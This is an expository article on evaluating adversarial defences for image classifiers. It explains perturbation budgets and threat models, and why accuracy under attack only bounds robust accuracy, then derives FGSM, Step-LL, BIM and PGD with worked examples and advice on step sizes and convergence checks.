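# Evaluating adversarial defences with FGSM, BIM, RAND+FGSM and substitute-model attacks: how the attacks work and what they miss

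## What an evaluation of a defence measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research deals with images. An attacker shifts the pixels of a photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it as some other object. An adversarial defence is a change to the classifier, its training or the processing of its inputs that is meant to keep its answers correct under such attacks. From about 2017, researchers tested many defences with the same few attacks and usually reported the percentage of test images that the defended model still classified correctly. That percentage is easy to misread because it depends on the attack as well as the defence.

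### The classifier, its loss and the budget

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour images), usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities F(x) that add up to one, and the predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. The notation follows *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the technical description of an IBM software library of attacks and defences.

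The loss L(x, y) measures how bad the prediction is when the true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, −log F_y(x), where F_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, y), which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Most attacks work mainly by changing the pixels in the directions that raise the loss.

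An attacker with no limits could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so an evaluation needs a rule about which changes are allowed. The usual rule is a perturbation budget ε in the ℓ∞ norm. It allows a changed image x′ if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, so every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε. The allowed images form a small cube around x, called the ℓ∞ ball.

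The usual budget is 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both, but writes the second as 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Early work on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, often used 16/256 (about 0.06), as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) did. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) still treats 8/255 as the standard evaluation budget for CIFAR-10.

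These numbers began as judgements about what people notice. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) kept its later ImageNet experiments to 16 steps or fewer because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all. The MNIST budget is much larger, and is usable only because digits are easy to read. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that a person can often still make out an MNIST digit with noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

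MNIST classifiers are also easy to defend, so a good score may owe more to the dataset than to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes nearly all changes of up to 0.3. When they put this rounding step in front of an ordinary network, an iterative attack with full access to the model caused an error rate of at most 11.4%.

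The perturbation size ε also limits the accuracy any defence can achieve. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this fact to challenge an earlier paper's reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, which came from testing with only one attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

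A result of 70% where the truth cannot exceed guessing shows how far apart two quantities can lie. One is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which no allowed perturbation makes the model wrong:

robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) with C(x′) = y for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

This is a worst case for each image, averaged over the images. Mądry and colleagues state the same idea in terms of loss, as the highest loss anywhere in the ball around each image, averaged over the images. Nobody can compute it by trying every perturbation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even an attacker who only moved each pixel up or down by the full ε would have 2⁷⁸⁴ candidates.

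So evaluators measure the second quantity, accuracy under attack. They run an attack A, which returns one candidate A(x) for each image, and count how often the model still gives the right label. An image that is safe everywhere in the ball is safe at A(x) as well. It follows that, for every attack that respects the budget,

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

and the measured number is an upper bound. On one image, an attacker's success settles the matter: anyone can check that no pixel moved by more than ε and that the label is wrong, and it makes no difference how the attacker found the image. Failure settles very little. An attack is a search procedure, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and when it finds nothing, either the model is robust there or the search missed a perturbation that exists. The search may have been too short, the gradients may have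 pointed nowhere useful, or the code may have contained a mistake.

A successful attack on one image proves a weakness only at that image. Jung and Szyller are right that a single adversarial example cannot refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy, because that claim allows for failures on 40% of images. To refute it, a critic has to find successful attacks on more than 40% of the test set.

The accuracy measured for a defended network depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model on adversarial examples and then tested it with increasingly strong attacks at ε = 0.3. It scored 98.8% on unmodified images and 95.6% under FGSM. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps from a random starting point, the same model scored 93.2% with 40 steps and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell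 further, from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

In ordinary testing, the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate, and a larger test set makes it more precise. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that under attack the error always favours the defence, because the loss an attack reaches can never exceed the true worst case. More test images do not remove this error. The paper calls the gap between the loss reached and the worst case the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can be very large. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that cleans up images before classification, fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to below 10% under the paper's attacks. The same attacks did not clearly lower the 47% accuracy of an adversarially trained network, so the original scores had ranked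 the weaker defence higher.

Since every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, evaluators can combine several by counting the model as wrong on an image if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another on images 3 to 6. Each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they show that robust accuracy is at most 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count over a separate average for each attack.

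Papers also report the same result using different measures. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD, which is an error rate of 54.2%. The attack success rate is about 48%, because this measure usually counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label of a given input. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be wide. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports 0% certified accuracy for a text classifier and about 50% accuracy under attacks that swap words for synonyms, so the robust accuracy lies somewhere in between. A loose proof method may fail on inputs that are safe, so a certified accuracy of 0% does not mean that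 the model is defenceless.

### What the attacker knows

The budget limits what an attacker may do to an image. A threat model adds the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label) and the attacker's knowledge. Evaluations of the same defence differ most in how much the attacker knows.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the defence, and its random draws | White-box with known randomness | Exact gradients of the computation that will classify the image |
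| Weights and the defence, but not its random draws | White-box | Gradients, averaged over many draws if the defence is random |
| Scores or probabilities for chosen inputs | Black-box with scores | Estimates of the gradient from differences between outputs |
| Predicted labels for chosen inputs | Black-box with labels only | Training a substitute model, or a search along the boundary between classes |
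| No outputs, only similar data and perhaps the training recipe | Non-interactive black-box | Adversarial examples made on another model, in the hope that they transfer |

The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. Tramèr and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows the architecture and the whole training procedure, including any defence in it, and lacks only the trained weights and the randomness of the training run. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) assume a black-box attacker who knows the details of neither the classifier nor the defence. A defence can look strong under the second assumption partly because no attack in the experiment was designed to get around it.

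Carlini and colleagues argue that the design of a defence should never count as a secret, even in a black-box test. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which the algorithm is public and only the key is private. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet that standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can compare the observed output with the expected one and subtract the difference.

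The defence by Samangouei and colleagues starts from random initial values. They tested it against an ordinary white-box attacker and, separately, against one who also has the random seed and so knows those values in advance.

White-box tests do not always make black-box tests unnecessary, even though an attacker with the weights can in principle do everything that an attacker without them can. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarially trained models that made more errors on examples computed on other networks than on single-step examples computed from their own gradients, and they advised researchers always to run both kinds of test.

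### Four attacks and the software that spread them

FGSM computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so it shows whether a single gradient is enough to find an error. It takes very little compute, but it was a strange choice for a security test. Its inventors proposed it to demonstrate how nearly linear neural networks are, and Carlini and colleagues stress that they never meant it as a strong attack. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it can change direction where the loss surface is curved.

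RAND+FGSM makes a small random move before its single gradient step. If it does much better than FGSM, the gradient at the original image was misleading. A substitute-model attack doesn't use the defended model's gradients. The attacker trains an imitation of the model, computes adversarial examples on it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of such examples to fool other models as well.

Shared software made these attacks routine. CleverHans, an open-source library, supplied reference versions of FGSM, BIM, PGD and others that a researcher could run with a few lines of code. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out that if every laboratory writes its own attacks, a high score may mean either a robust model or a weak implementation. They also offer a sample sentence for reporting results, in which a test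 set modified by FGSM at ε = 0.3 yields 97.9% accuracy.

However, they went too far in assuring users that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". Correct code removes one reason an attack may fail, but even a correctly implemented FGSM may fail because it takes only a single step.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that Nicolae and colleagues describe, provided eighteen attacks through one interface for TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks. A fault in shared code can affect every evaluation that uses it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks, which scores each by how close it comes to the best combined result of them all. APGD, a version of PGD, reached 90.9% of that optimum on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in the Toolbox. The original study, *AttackBench* (2024), shows that the Toolbox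 figure is for attacks limited by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all pixel changes, so it isn't direct evidence about the Toolbox's ℓ∞ attacks. It does show that implementations of the same named attack can differ widely in strength.

Testing a defence with FGSM, BIM, RAND+FGSM and substitute-model attacks is a convention with no official definition, and papers differ in which of the four they include. Samangouei and colleagues, who built their experiments on CleverHans, used FGSM, RAND+FGSM, an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, and FGSM on a substitute model. They mention iterative FGSM, which is BIM, but leave it out, reasoning that their selection covers "a good breadth of attack algorithms". Later papers copied parts of this set-up for comparison. *Defense-VAE* (2018) repeated the substitute-model test with FGSM alone at ε = 0.3, and *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional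 Generative Model Inversion* (2022) added PGD to that test.

Other evaluations use different sets of attacks. *Rank Matters* (2024) used FGSM, BIM, PGD and a single-pixel attack. Its BIM and PGD have the same budget, step size and number of steps and differ only in the random start, so PGD adds little to BIM. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test and calls it the most widely used evaluation method in the literature. Carlini and colleagues made extensive recommendations but declined to name a definitive set of experiments, which they thought nobody could draw up.

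## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation and finds the change to the input, within the budget, that raises this approximation most. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method along with a theory of why adversarial examples exist, though the theory has not lasted as well as the method.

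### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) at the original image and δ for the change x′ − x. For small changes,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where n is the number of pixel values. The attacker cannot alter the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Because the ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel gives the attack:

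x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The approximation then rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every pixel by the full amount allowed, ε. Suppose three pixels have gradient entries of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 0.1. FGSM moves them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.062. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that the first pixel just reaches the limit, moves them by 0.1, −0.02 and 0.004, for a predicted rise of only about 0.052.

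After the step, the attacker clips every pixel to the valid range. A black pixel cannot become darker, so on MNIST clipping cancels part of the step. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, and a change δ shifts that score by w·δ. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 0.3, FGSM moves every pixel by 0.3 in the harmful direction, so the score shifts by 784 × 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 2.35. If each pixel instead moves by 0.3 up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is then zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.3 × √784 = 0.084. The FGSM shift is √784 = 28 times that standard deviation.

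In logistic regression, a score of 2 for the true class corresponds to a probability of 88%. FGSM lowers the score to −0.35 and the probability to 41%, so the label changes. Random noise of one standard deviation leaves the probability between 87% and 89%. FGSM's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, from about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image to about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

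This is why tolerance of random noise is little evidence of robustness to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise of up to ε per pixel, and FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. They also attacked a linear model, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for such a model, meaning that no other change within the budget increases the loss more.

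### The results of 2014

The same paper attacked several kinds of network. Most were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (a single linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
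| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

None of these models had a defence, so their figures are of historical interest and don't set a standard for judging defences. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not comparable with the later budget of 8/255.

The speed of FGSM also made adversarial training practical. Earlier attacks ran a slow optimisation for each image, whereas FGSM could produce fresh examples throughout training. A maxout network trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images had an error rate of 17.9% under FGSM, down from 89.4%. Its average confidence in the images it misclassified was still 81.4%.

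### The linearity hypothesis and the evidence against it

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas many researchers had suspected extreme non-linearity. Designers favour near-linear units because they make training easier, but small changes to the input add up in these units as they do in logistic regression.

They had reasonable evidence for the hypothesis. One step was enough to fool most of the networks they tried, and the RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, had almost no confidence in its wrong answers. The hypothesis could also explain transfer, because the same perturbation should fool different networks if they all learn something close to the same linear classifier. When a maxout network and a softmax regression both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the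 time, compared with only 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

The hypothesis has not held up well as a general explanation. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites work by Tanay and Griffin, who found classes on which linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples, so linearity alone is not enough to cause them. It also cites later evidence from Krotov and Hopfield supporting the hypothesis.

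Direct measurements are harder to reconcile with it. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, is made of many linear pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every piece along a straight line between two images. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces. For a normally trained network, the pieces were typically 1.36 times as dense in that direction as in a random one. The number of pieces would matter little if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, so they also compared the gradients along the line with the gradient at the start. The average difference was more than 250%.

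Tramèr and colleagues found similar results when they compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on an undefended ImageNet network, Inception v3. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Mądry and colleagues even found successful perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations matched the gradient less closely.

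Networks trained for robustness were also more linear near their inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they had up to five times fewer linear pieces. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) trained networks to behave linearly near each image and found that this made their gradients less misleading. In the linear approximation, the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so a linear loss is dangerous only if it is steep, and a defender wants one that is nearly flat.

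Part of the 2014 argument survives. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) established the result in its title for networks with random weights, and *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) still uses a local linear approximation to choose which wrong class to target. However, researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the hypothesis. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can combine slight changes to many overlapping features into a large effect, much as in the 784-pixel example but inside the network. In small artificial models, more superposition made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a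 real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

### Step-LL: aiming at the least likely class

FGSM pushes the image away from its true label without choosing a new one. On ImageNet that can produce dull errors, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* therefore aimed at the class that the network considers least likely for the image, which usually looks nothing like the true one. The one-step version, which Tramèr and colleagues call Step-LL, is

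x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL)), where y_LL is the class with the lowest probability F_y(x)

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants a low loss when the least likely class is treated as the correct label. The formula does not use the true label, which proved important for adversarial training.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 networks on ImageNet with one-step attacks. The network they trained on FGSM images scored 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on FGSM images, depending on ε, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to classify. When they trained and tested with Step-LL instead, accuracy fell as expected, from 77.3% on clean images to between 72.0% and 73.4% under attack.

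They called the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label y in a single, predictable step, so the signs of the perturbation carry information about y. A network trained on many such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them as well as from the image. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an example correctly when the attack used the true label and wrongly when it did not. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

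Researchers had not noticed label leaking in the earlier MNIST work because the effect was small. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors FGSM caused.

They advised against testing with FGSM and the true label, and suggested using the network's own predicted label instead. This only partly fixes the problem. It stops the network from gaining credit for images it would otherwise get wrong, but when the network classifies the clean image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so FGSM produces the same perturbation and the attack is no stronger. Predicted-label FGSM also works poorly in training. A network trained with it scored 40% to 43% under ordinary FGSM, while networks trained with Step-LL scored 72% to 76%.

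A network can come to depend heavily on these patterns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with single steps from random starting points, at a budget of 16/255. The final network scored 80.8% on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under ten steps of PGD. They suspected that the perturbations contained patterns typical of each class, so they added a training penalty on such patterns. Accuracy then fell to 44.2% under FGSM but rose to 34.0% under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have favoured the first network.

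### What a score under FGSM shows

FGSM tests only one corner of the cube of allowed images. If the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget, that corner is close to the worst case, so accuracy under FGSM is close to robust accuracy. If the loss curves, it may peak partway along the step or in some other direction, where FGSM would miss it.

Even against undefended networks, a larger single step is not always a stronger attack. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at ε = 2, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, but accuracy then stayed about level until ε = 32. Kurakin and colleagues found that Step-LL left an undefended network with 27.2% accuracy at ε = 4 and 29.5% at ε = 16. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every image allowed at 4 is also allowed at 16, so the larger step must have missed errors that the smaller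 one found.

High accuracy under FGSM may therefore mean only that the gradient at the original image points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Training on one-step examples can cause this. One of the networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained with Step-LL kept 73.9% accuracy against that attack at ε = 16, but only about 1.5% when they repeated the attack in small steps with the same limit on the total change to the image.

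In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues rule out FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, noting that many defences achieve near-perfect scores against it. They allow it as one component, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* uses it this way in its broader security score.

FGSM is worth keeping in that role because if one gradient step already breaks a defence, the evaluator can skip a longer search. FGSM examples also transfer fairly well between models. At ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues found that 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 46% for BIM.

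FGSM also helps find mistakes. Higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean inputs suggests label leaking. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones. If BIM finds fewer errors than FGSM on the same network and with the same budget, BIM probably has a bug in its code or a step size that is too large.

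## BIM: many small steps, and how to choose their size and number

BIM applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps. FGSM's only setting is the budget ε. BIM also needs a step size α and a number of steps N, and choosing them poorly can make BIM weaker than FGSM.

### One iteration

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced the method. If x₀ is the original image and xₜ is the image after t steps, the next image is

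xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

In each iteration the attacker does four things:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip every pixel to the budget and to the valid pixel range.

The clipping limits depend on the original image, so no pixel changes by more than ε in total, however many steps the attacker takes. On the 0-to-255 scale with ε = 4, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 96 and 104. One that started at 253 must stay between 249 and 255, the maximum.

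Suppose α is 1 and the gradient for the first of these pixels has the signs +, +, −, +, + over five steps. The pixel moves from 100 to 101, 102, 101, 102 and 103. FGSM would use only the first sign and set the pixel to 104. If the signs are instead +, −, −, −, −, BIM ends at 97, below the original value, while FGSM still gives 104.

A made-up loss with two pixels shows why this helps. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the pixels, let ε be 1, and suppose the loss rises by δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − δ₁δ₂. At the original image the gradient is (1, 0.2), so FGSM raises both pixels by 1. The loss then rises by only 0.2, because once the first pixel is brighter, brightening the second one lowers the loss. BIM with α = 0.25 corrects the second pixel after one step:

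| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Rise in loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | (0.75, −0.05) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (1, −0.3) |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.89 | (1.25, −0.55) |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.4 | (1.5, −0.8) |
| 5 | 1 | −0.75 | 1.6 | (1.75, −0.8) |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 1.8 | (2, −0.8) |

No allowed change raises the loss by more than 1.8, so BIM finds the worst case here in six steps. Four steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, but stopping there would raise the loss by only 1.4. The second pixel needed two extra steps because its first step went in the wrong direction and had to be undone.

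### The original settings

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps:

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

The paper describes this rule as a heuristic that lets the image reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. The rule leaves few spare steps for correcting wrong moves. At ε = 4 there is only one, so a pixel that moves once in the wrong direction can end at most 3 from its original value. At ε = 8 a pixel can make one wrong move and still reach the edge, and at ε = 16 it can make two.

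On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, BIM with these settings lowered the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 more than FGSM did at every ε below about 48. Above that, BIM stopped improving, while FGSM reduced accuracy to almost zero at ε = 128. BIM is allowed to produce any image that FGSM produces at the same ε, so at the largest values it failed to find some images that fool the model. This matters little in practice, since FGSM at ε = 128 makes the picture unrecognisable to people as well.

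The paper also described an iterative version of Step-LL, which takes the same small steps towards the least likely class. This attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

### How far an attack can reach

In N steps a pixel can travel at most Nα. To reach the edge of the budget from its original value it needs

N ≥ ε/α

and to cross from one edge to the other it needs

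N ≥ 2ε/α

An attack that fails the first condition searches a smaller cube than the one the evaluator reports. The second condition matters for pixels that start on the wrong side or move there early in the attack.

Published settings vary widely by this measure. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes a popular PyTorch attack library and gives an example call for each attack. The appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) sets α to 0.15ε, with 20 steps for attacking a model directly and 10 for examples meant to transfer to another model.

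| Setting | Step size | Steps | Furthest travel | Steps to reach the edge | Steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, BIM at ε = 4/255 | 1/255 | 4 | ε | 4 | 8 |
| Kim, PGD at ε = 8/255 | 4/255 | 2 | ε | 2 | 4 |
| Kim, another PGD example at ε = 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε | 4 | 8 |
| Dong and colleagues, direct attack | 0.15ε | 20 | 3ε | 7 | 14 |
| Dong and colleagues, transfer attack | 0.15ε | 10 | 1.5ε | 7 | 14 |

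With Kim's BIM settings, a pixel reaches the edge only if its gradient has the same sign at all four steps. If one sign differs, the pixel ends 2/255 from its original value, half the budget. These calls show how to use the library, and anyone who copies them into an evaluation will run a weak attack. With 20 steps of 0.15ε, a pixel can reach one edge and then move almost all the way to the other.

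In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), BIM with the default α of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM because it had too little reach. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions from 43 numerical features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They tested ten budgets from 0 to 0.30. They call their iterative attack PGD, but they describe it without a random start, so it is BIM. It always took ten steps. After the weak result with the default α, they tried other step sizes. The last column gives accuracy averaged over the budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

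| Attack | Furthest travel in ten steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget, in one step | 0.713 |
| α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

Rajhans and Khawarev blame the clipping at small budgets and consider the effect specific to tabular data rescaled in this way. They mistakenly treat ten steps of 0.01 as enough to cover a budget of 0.30, but these cover only 0.10, so the attack could not reach the edge at the six largest budgets. Clipping at small budgets does no harm, since it leaves a feature at the edge, where FGSM would also put it. The only step sizes that beat FGSM are the two that can cover the full 0.30, and the same would happen with images. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend α = ε/N, recalculated for each budget, but this would let a feature reach the edge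 only if its gradient never changed sign.

If BIM does worse than FGSM, its step size may therefore be either too small or too large. A step size that is too small is most likely when an evaluator plots accuracy against ε and keeps α and N fixed, because the attack then falls further short of the budget as ε grows. The curve levels off, and the model looks more robust at large budgets than it is.

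### What PGD adds

PGD starts at a random point within the budget, usually by adding to each pixel a number drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, and then takes the same steps as BIM. "Projection" in the name means moving a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the same as clipping each pixel. Kim switches off the random start in the main PGD example, which makes the attack the same as BIM.

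A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading, or when the loss has several peaks within the budget and the path from the original image leads to a low one. It also means the attack needs more steps, because a pixel may start near one edge of its allowed range and have to move to the other. With N steps of size α, the share of pixels that can reach a given edge is Nα/(2ε), up to a maximum of 1. At ε = 8/255, that share is half with two steps of 4/255 and seven eighths with seven steps of 2/255. The attack needs at least 2ε/α steps for every pixel to be able to reach either edge.

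Evaluators often run PGD several times from different random points and count the attack as successful on an image if any run succeeds. If one run has a 10% chance of success on an image, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. Restarts don't help on an image where every starting point leads to failure. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the size of the perturbation an attack needs by 10%, and that ten or more starting points have worked well. They don't think every experiment needs random starts, but recommend checking at least once whether they change the result.

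For a fixed amount of computing time, more restarts mean fewer steps. Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack on their MNIST network used more steps and more restarts, so we can't tell which of them made it more successful.

Testing with both BIM and PGD adds little, because BIM is effectively one more PGD restart that begins at the original image. Carlini and colleagues call the two nearly identical and advise evaluators to run one of them alongside a different kind of attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the gradient of the same loss on the same model, so separate columns for them in a results table don't represent three independent tests. If that gradient is useless throughout the perturbation budget, all three attacks will fail.

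### Checking that the attack has converged

An attack has converged when more computation of the same kind no longer finds more errors. Having enough steps to cross the whole perturbation budget does not guarantee convergence. At ε = 8/255, a pixel can cross the budget in 16 steps of 1/255, but according to Carlini and colleagues, direct attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of that size to converge. They mention cases that took a million. The number of steps needed is usually proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size α.

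They recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps, at least for a few images. The curve should rise and then flatten, and if it is still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. They see little reason to limit the number of steps, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

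The doubling test can miss a step size that is too large. If α is 2ε, each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack visits only the corners of the cube. It may keep jumping between the same few corners, and doubling the steps would then change nothing. The evaluator should therefore vary α as well. Halving α and doubling N is a useful comparison because it keeps the furthest travel the same but lets the attack follow the loss more closely. Automatic schedules make some of these adjustments. The version of PGD in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes.

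Plotting the loss at each step for a single image can show what has gone wrong. The loss should rise, apart from small dips. If it repeatedly jumps up and down, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step. If it is still climbing steadily at the end, the attack needs more steps. If it never changes, the gradient may be zero or the code may be wrong.

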